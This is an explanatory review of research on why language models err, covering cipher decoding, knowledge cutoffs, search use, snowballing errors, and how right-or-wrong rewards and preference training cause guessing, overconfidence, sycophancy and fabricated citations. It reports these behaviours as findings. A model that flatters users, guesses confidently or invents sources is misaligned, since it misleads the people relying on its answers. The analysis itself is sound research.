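*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on simple tasks with one correct answer. One task was to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and jokes, so it is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse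 yet."

Accuracy depended on the probability of the correct answer as well as the familiarity of the task. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was likely, and 53% when it was unlikely.

Next-token training can explain this pattern. Suppose the model's imperfect decoding of the letters favours an unusual word over a common one by three to one, but the common word is ten times as frequent in ordinary text. Combining the two gives the common word a probability of 10/13, or 77%. The common word is therefore the best guess on ordinary text, but choosing it produces errors wherever the unusual word is correct. A program that decoded the letters exactly would make no errors, so the Bayes error is zero.

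OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), its accuracy on ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words as reliably as from the first letters, but used many more tokens for the second letters. On a harder version of a sorting task, o1 again did better on alphabetical order than on reverse alphabetical order. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts with a written strategy helped older models most on the less common cipher shifts, so better instructions alone can fix some of these errors.

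*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but only 0–11% in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let six coding agents write files, run their programs and submit up to three solutions per problem in four of these languages.

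| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (mostly familiar Python code) | Four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27.

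A written description of the method hardly helped the weaker agents. A library of Python helper functions raised Sonnet's score from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were therefore much more robust to this shift than the less capable ones, although both scored almost the same on familiar code. Size may not fully explain this, because the models also differ in training and in how long they reason.

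### Facts that change after training

Developers stop collecting training text at a date called the knowledge cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Across models, accuracy fell gradually, roughly in a straight line, as the guidelines became more recent, and the decline began well before the cutoff. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear in fewer documents than old ones. Some errors that appear to be caused by the cutoff may therefore be errors about rare facts.

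Other tests show modest declines. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about research results. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.67 on results published before its cutoff and 0.57 on later ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The earlier and later questions were different, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the decline.

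The form of the questions matters too. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline in performance after their training cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers. Their performance did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Steady performance after the cutoff therefore does not prove that a model's knowledge is current.

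Larger models do better overall. Llama 3.2 3B chose the current guideline 53.6% of the time, well below GPT-5, and the outdated one 27.1% of the time. But *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier work in which the performance of newer, more capable models often declined faster on questions about later events. Both results are consistent with the bound, because a better model has learned more of the old answers, so its accuracy can fall further when those answers change.

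A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is outdated, because it may have learned that answer from many reliable documents. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six small open models about posts and companies whose leaders or owners might have changed. They measured how often a detection method ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on correctness or uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.56, while a classifier trained to find changed facts from the models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The activations cannot contain a change that happened after training, so the classifier probably detects signs that a fact is likely to change.

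#### Search helps only if the model looks

A search tool can supply newer facts. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on fast-changing facts from 48.6% to 70.1%. To explain the remaining errors, they gave the models only the pages that supported the right answer, then added back the other search results. Conflicting information was the main problem for the two best systems, which could answer from the right pages alone but made mistakes when outdated or irrelevant pages were included. Changes in the facts also caused most of the mistakes that the researchers found in the benchmark's own answers.

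A model may also fail to search. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight leading models on people who had died or left office after the models' cutoffs. For example, a direct question asked whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. An indirect question asked which veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword, and recommending Hoare counted as an error.

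With high reasoning effort and their own search tools, the models almost always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect questions, their accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.5% to 69%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 92%. The median drop for people who had left office was 15 points, perhaps because models are more likely to check who holds a post than whether someone is alive.

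Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, without search, had recommended the person in all three attempts, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary requests. But the comparison shows that the missing fact was easy to find. In the runs where the researchers recorded the searches, most errors about deaths occurred because the model had run no search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning effort helped mainly because the model ran such searches more often.

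### When a model continues from its own mistakes

Long outputs give a model many chances to make a mistake. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that 1,000 steps contain no error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. Some researchers have concluded from calculations like this that models writing one token at a time cannot produce long, reliable outputs.

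Real errors are not independent, and the direction of the effect depends on why they are related. One mistake can lead to others because the model continues from a false statement. Errors can also be concentrated in a few difficult outputs, leaving the rest without errors. The table shows both effects for outputs of 1,000 steps.

| Pattern of errors | Outputs with no errors | Average errors per output |
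|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 0.1% chance of error | 37% | 1.0 |
| The chance is 0.1% until the first error, then 1% | 37% | 4.3 |
| A tenth of outputs have a 1% chance per step, the rest have none | 90% | 1.0 |

A model can also correct its own mistakes and still end with the right answer. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program to generate a new version, which passed every test. The calculation treats the first attempt as a permanent failure.

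#### Do larger models snowball more?

In July 2026, Chakrabarti argued in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that hallucinations accumulate faster in larger models. In the study, 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters wrote long answers about people and other topics. Claude split the answers into separate claims and checked them, using web search for two of the three sets of prompts. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to show how the chance that a claim was unsupported varied with its position in the answer. The table gives the fitted rates for four Qwen3 models on one of the sets, LongFact++.

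| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported claims at the start | At the end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

The claim about larger models rests on the relative rise, which depends heavily on the starting rate. On a set of biographies, the relative rise was 39 times as large for the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as for the one with 1.7 billion. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported at the start, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11% in relative terms. In percentage points, the rise on LongFact++ was largest for the model with 4 billion parameters. The largest model made far fewer errors at both the start and the end.

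A claim's position in a text is also an imperfect measure of how much errors have accumulated. Writers often begin with the best-known facts about a subject, so later claims may be harder to get right even if no earlier mistake affects them.

Chakrabarti therefore also took answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and compared the claims that followed each kind. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was unsupported 80% of the time after an unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one. For the model with 8 billion parameters, these rates were 50% and 29%. Both rates fell with model size, but the gap between them grew. This is consistent with snowballing, but neighbouring claims could also both be unsupported because they share a difficult subtopic.

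An experiment gives stronger evidence that word choice matters. Chakrabarti used a larger model to spot risky points in a smaller model's answer and adjust its next-token probabilities there. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, but the adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities, so it may also bring in some of that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to models that check their work before answering.

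### What next-token training costs when the model is too simple

Errors can grow with length even without exposure bias. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when a model family cannot represent the true distribution, as a trigram model cannot for most English text. They compare whole outputs using the squared Hellinger distance:

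$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outputs in common. If a grader scores outputs from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below the average for the true distribution.

If the model family contains the true distribution, next-token training brings this distance towards zero as data grows, at a rate that need not depend on the output length H. If the family does not contain the true distribution, training can choose a model whose squared distance is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can have this problem.

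*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Each output has 10,000 tokens, each 0 or 1, and the model has one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. In one context out of 10,000, every token should be 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of σ(θ), where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for recall scores. In all other contexts, the tokens are fair coin tosses, and the model gives 1 a probability of σ(θ/100).

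| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 in common contexts (should be 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Probability of a 1 in the rare context (should be 1) | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Squared distance from the true distribution | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

Setting θ to 0 makes the model perfect in all but one context in 10,000. Raising it to 1 adds about 0.125 nats to the loss of each common output but lowers the loss of each rare one by 3,799 nats, or 0.38 nats on average. Next-token training therefore leads to θ = 1, although this makes the squared distance about 300 times larger. The gain is useless in practice because the chance of writing 10,000 ones in a row is still almost zero.

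This error is training-induced, because the same model with θ = 0 would avoid most of it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another method can keep the factor constant at any length, but it requires an impractical search. For a simple family of models with binary tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose factor grows only with √H. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model from the family. Some training-induced error may therefore be avoidable in principle but take too much computation to remove. These results are worst cases for simple models, and nobody has measured how much error this adds in large transformers.

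### Which remedy fits which shift?

| Cause of the error | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changed after the cutoff | Newer training text or search | The model has to notice that a fact needs checking |
| The task was rare in training | Wider training or suitable tools | Weaker models may not use the tools well |
| The model continued from its own mistake | Training on the model's own outputs | Someone has to judge those outputs |
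| The answer depends on a future chance event | None, except abstaining or giving probabilities | The information does not exist yet |

Forecasting errors can have several of these causes at once. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), models answered questions generated from daily news, and their accuracy declined from 2020 to 2024. Giving them recent articles improved their accuracy but did not stop the decline. Even with newer information, some uncertainty remains until the event happens.

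Training on a model's own outputs addresses exposure bias directly. One method, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the earlier tokens in a training passage with tokens the model predicted, but the original continuation may no longer fit. If the passage reads "toast with jam" and the model predicted "eggs" instead of "toast", the training target is still "with jam". Sequence-level training avoids this by scoring complete outputs that the model generates, though the result then depends on the scoring rule. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice and whether changing the training objective fixes it.

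## Which errors do rewards and grading rules create?

Training a model on its own complete answers requires a rule for scoring them, and a badly chosen rule creates new errors. The most common rule for factual questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Many school exams use the same rule, which is why students answer every question, even when they have to guess.

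### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, however unsure the model is. Their proof covers any grader that gives each response either 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one of a finite list of possible responses. Let p(r) be the probability, judged from what the model knows, that the grader accepts response r. These probabilities add up to the expected number of accepted responses, which cannot be less than one:

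$$\sum_r p(r) \;=\; \text{expected number of accepted responses} \;\ge\; 1$$

Abstentions add nothing to the sum, so at least one other response must have a probability of acceptance above zero. A response's expected score equals that probability, so the best guess has an expected score above zero, while every abstention scores zero. If a question has no acceptable answer, guessing also scores zero.

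Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. A model knows the answers to 600 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 400 correctly.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 640 | 360 | 0 | 640 | 280 |
| Abstain when unsure | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Guessing adds 40 points under the usual rule, and the 360 false answers it also produces do not lower the score. If the rule instead subtracts a point for each error, abstaining scores 320 points higher than guessing.

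If an error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − L(1 − p) points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% with a one-point penalty and zero with no penalty. In the example, abstaining is the better policy if the penalty is more than a ninth of a point.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards (public rankings of models), mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the multiple-choice science test GPQA, gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' messages out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help with the problem scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual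 errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. The HELM project, which runs one of the four leaderboards, includes hundreds of tests, and some of these treat "I don't know" as correct. One includes a question about which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb, with no evidence against either. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

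Headline results seldom include calibration measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

### One model with two policies

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much a model's policy on guessing can change its error rate. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two small OpenAI models, first without mentioning grading and then with a statement that only correct answers earn credit.

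| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, grading not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, grading not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. With it, GPT-5-mini makes about as many errors as o4-mini and is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini has the same weights in both runs, so its knowledge did not change. Most of the original 56-point difference in errors came from the models' policies on when to answer.

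The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered before.

GPT-5-mini still answered too readily for a test that penalises errors. If each error deducted a point, its first result would be −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's would be −56.2. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, which is better than both. The comparison does not show why o4-mini guesses by default, because the two models' training differed in many ways.

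### Does post-training add errors or only confidence?

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows more directly what later training does. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was less so. But in a 2025 talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala noted that the same post-training reduced hallucination. A model can therefore become less calibrated while making fewer false statements.

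Newer models show a similar split between accuracy and calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, whose questions have four options and no way to abstain. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. They also ran the post-trained models without the chat-format markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies.

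| Average of six models | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Post-training made the models more accurate and much more overconfident. The chat format slightly increased both effects, but most of the overconfidence was present without it.

In the largest comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions with free-form answers. It used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. Calibration error was higher after post-training in every pair, and rose from about 0.02 to 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence grew by a factor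 of 10 to 35.

Removing the chat format reduced these confident errors, but in the three post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested this way, they were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. That test counted only confident errors, so the evidence that calibration error itself persists without the chat format comes from the MMLU study.

The same study does not show whether post-training produced more wrong answers, because its accuracy figures conflict. In the main results, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 55% to 46% after post-training. In an appendix that reports the two question sets separately, its accuracy rises on both, from 32% to 43% and from 49% to 62%. Calibration error rises sharply in both the main results and the appendix. Together with the MMLU results, this supports the conclusion that post-training makes models more confident in their wrong answers,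 but not that it generally makes them wrong more often.

Misplaced confidence is still harmful because people and programs use confidence to decide which answers to check. If a program accepted every answer with at least 95% confidence, the main results suggest that 2.6% of the answers it accepted from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would be wrong, compared with 10.7% from the post-trained version. Asking a model the same question again to see whether its answer changes does not help much either. When Huang and colleagues did this for questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

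The published intermediate versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models, show when the confidence appears. Tülu 3's developers trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages.

| Stage | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, out of 22,267 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63 |
| After imitating demonstrations | 258 |
| After training on preferences | 621 |
| After rewards for verifiably correct answers | 852 |

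Confident errors had quadrupled before the model received any reward. The people or programs that write demonstrations usually know the answers, so most demonstrations are confident. A model that imitates them learns to sound confident about facts it does not know.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The next stage of training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any habit of the judges or mistake in the reward model can become a pattern in the chatbot's answers.

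Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that the reward models they tested consistently preferred answers with higher stated confidence, whether the answers were good or bad. They compared two copies of the same answer, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. Chatbots trained with a standard reward model became less well calibrated, although their accuracy generally improved. Calibration was better when the researchers corrected the reward model and kept the training prompts the same, so the reward caused at least part of the overconfidence.

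Preference training can also increase confidence through the shape of its loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Let m be a scaled measure of how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss on the pair and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = -\ln\sigma(m), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\sigma(-m) < 0$$

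The slope is negative for every finite m, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Going from m = 2 to m = 4, for example, cuts it from 0.13 to 0.02. A single verdict per pair doesn't show how much judges disagree. If the data instead recorded that 60% of judges preferred the first answer and 40% the second, the loss would be lowest at m = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and widening the gap further would raise it.

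Huang and colleagues tested what happens when this training goes on too long. Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors after one pass over the preference data and 2,409 after eight, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they trained it on the same data with a limit on m, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its original accuracy.

#### Sycophancy

Judges may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues as evidence that human feedback can increase sycophancy.

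Suppose users often say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and judges compare a reply that agrees with one that says it is Canberra. If 40% of the judges check the fact and the rest choose the more agreeable reply, the judges will choose the reply that agrees in 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that predicts these choices accurately will give that reply the higher score. Training that maximises this score can make the chatbot agree nearly every time, unless a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. More comparisons from the same judges would not help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

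A sycophantic error differs from a guess because the model can give the right answer when the user expresses no opinion, so asking the same question with and without the user's opinion can expose the error.

A model can reasonably shift somewhat towards the user's view, though, because users sometimes have information that the model lacks. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model assigns 90% probability to the first, and the user, who is right 70% of the time on such questions, insists on the second. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for the first answer should fall to 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%. The model should therefore keep its answer but express less confidence in it.

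Chatbots defer to users in some settings but favor their own answers in others. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six post-trained models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each was to be correct. On average, the models rated an answer 16 to 27 percentage points more likely to be correct when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A chatbot can therefore be overconfident in its own answer and still give way when a user objects.

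### Rewards for correctness alone

For mathematics, code and short factual questions, a program can check answers in place of human judges. This stops the judges' preference for confident or agreeable replies from affecting the reward, but the usual reward is still the same right-or-wrong rule that favours guessing.

Many developers sample a group of answers to each question and compare each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, and the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The average is −0.75. The right answer is 1.75 above it, so training makes that answer more likely. The abstentions and wrong answers are all 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally. If the group contains no right answer, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the question.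 Training with this reward therefore discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes gets right, and never encourages it.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training the same model with different objectives. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across four sets of factual questions, answered without a search tool.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
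|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reward: +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward: +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. Changing it lowered the error rate by 42.8 percentage points and accuracy by 5.7, so about two thirds of the errors under the right-or-wrong reward were training-induced. Imitating correct answers caused even more errors, because it also taught the model never to abstain but did not improve its accuracy. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy on factual questions but eliminated abstention.

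The habit of always answering extends to questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with rewards for correct answers, then gave them problems with essential information missing. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a board and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The numbers could be 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or 18 to 52 with 21 erased. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased.

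After this training, the four models declined to answer at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in Song and colleagues' own test. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters declined 73% to 90%, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters still declined only 1%. The second run changed both the training questions and what earned a reward, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The questions alone could matter, because training only on solvable problems does little to reward checking whether a problem can be solved.

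Rewarding a model for correct answers also doesn't keep its stated confidence accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
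| Average of other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

After training, calibration error fell on the trained task and rose on the others. A model that always claims to be 100% sure has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which would be 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the others. The trained model's results match both figures. Its calibration error fell on the trained task because more of its answers were right, while its stated confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

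A second measure supports this reading. A randomly chosen right answer should usually have higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Damani and colleagues found that, after training, this was true no more often than chance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports nearly the same result for a smaller Qwen model, with scores of 0.50 to 0.53 in four tests (chance is 0.50).

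### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues wrote that language models "are optimized to be good test-takers". The main objection is that developers do not usually train a model on its benchmark scores. The proof shows which response earns the most on a test. It explains how a chatbot behaves only if developers choose their models and training methods by such scores and those choices make the model guess. Kalai and colleagues accept in their plain-language summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in his 2025 talk.

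The evidence is stronger for the effect of rewards on guessing, because Wei and colleagues changed only the reward and the error rate changed greatly. But their experiment used short factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Companies train chatbots with a combination of demonstrations, preferences and several kinds of reward, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes to a commercial chatbot's errors.

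Fabricated citations show how hard it is to trace an error in a finished model to a reward. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 open checkpoints from different stages of training. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that a reply contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Across all questions, asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the rate from 34% to 74%. A request that did not mention sources but asked for an equally long answer raised it only to 45%.

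A reward for answers that merely look well sourced could explain these results, but so could instruction following, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when a user asks for them. Base models fabricated less partly because they rarely cited anything. Most of the increase in fabrication came from imitating demonstrations, before any training on preferences. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but it did not. He concludes that proving the reward's role would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

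The evidence that benchmarks shape developers' choices is weaker. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores throughout development to select data, designs and algorithms. As an illustration, they had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a team that ranked methods by accuracy would reject this one. The test doesn't show whether any company has made such a choice.

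Developers can evidently accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors, at least on some tests, even when the main benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its default policy gave it a lower accuracy score on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects more broadly that hallucination is a structural property of transformers and that incentives change only its surface form. Part of this objection is consistent with the singleton theorem, which also predicts errors in a base model that has never been scored on a benchmark. But for the person asking, the difference between a false date and "I don't know" is more than superficial. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, changing only the reward cut false answers by two thirds without giving the model any new facts.

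None of these studies compares models selected by accuracy with models selected by a score that penalises errors, so the size of the benchmarks' own effect on hallucination is still unknown.

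## How much error do better objectives remove?

Penalising wrong answers can stop a model from giving them, but it does not supply the right ones. Most of the errors that a better objective removes therefore become non-answers. How many right answers the model also withholds depends on how well it can tell them from wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

If a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. C. K. Chow worked out the theory behind this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can reject doubtful cases.

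A confidence threshold also gives the fewest errors for any chosen number of answers. Suppose a model answers a question on which it has a 40% chance of being right and declines another on which it has a 70% chance. Answering the second question instead of the first keeps the number of answers the same and removes 0.3 errors on average. No such swap is possible if the model answers only the questions on which it is most confident.

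In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 200 correctly, and chances of 80%, 60%, 35% and 10% on each question in the next four groups of 200. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Least certain group answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
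|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 190 | 10 | 5% | 180 | 160 | **100** |
| 80% | 40% | 350 | 50 | 13% | 300 | **200** | −100 |
| 60% | 60% | 470 | 130 | 22% | **340** | 80 | −700 |
| 35% | 80% | 540 | 260 | 33% | 280 | −240 | −1,800 |
| 10% | 100% | 560 | 440 | 44% | 120 | −760 | −3,400 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The best score for each penalty, in bold, occurs where Chow's rule predicts. Changing the penalty moves the model along the curve but never produces a new right answer. Reducing coverage from 100% to 40% removes 390 errors but also 210 right answers.

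Suppose another model also gets 56% of the questions right but is equally unsure about all of them. If it abstains on a random 60% of the questions, 44% of its remaining answers are still wrong. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, it loses an average of 0.76 points per answer, so it scores best by answering nothing. The Qwen model that Damani and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards was close to this case, because its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

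### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for errors depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in each question. The rule can set a penalty for errors or an equivalent credit for abstaining. For example, losing three points for an error creates the same incentive as earning 75% credit for "I don't know".

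They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without the consistency check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's average score per question.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rule not stated, errors free | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors free | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
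| Without the check | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| With the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The first two columns are two scores for the same answers, and the difference between them is the error rate. Without the check, the model got about 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. With it, the model got 61% right and 9% wrong, and abstained on the other 30%. The check removed two thirds of the errors but, as with GPT-5, lowered accuracy.

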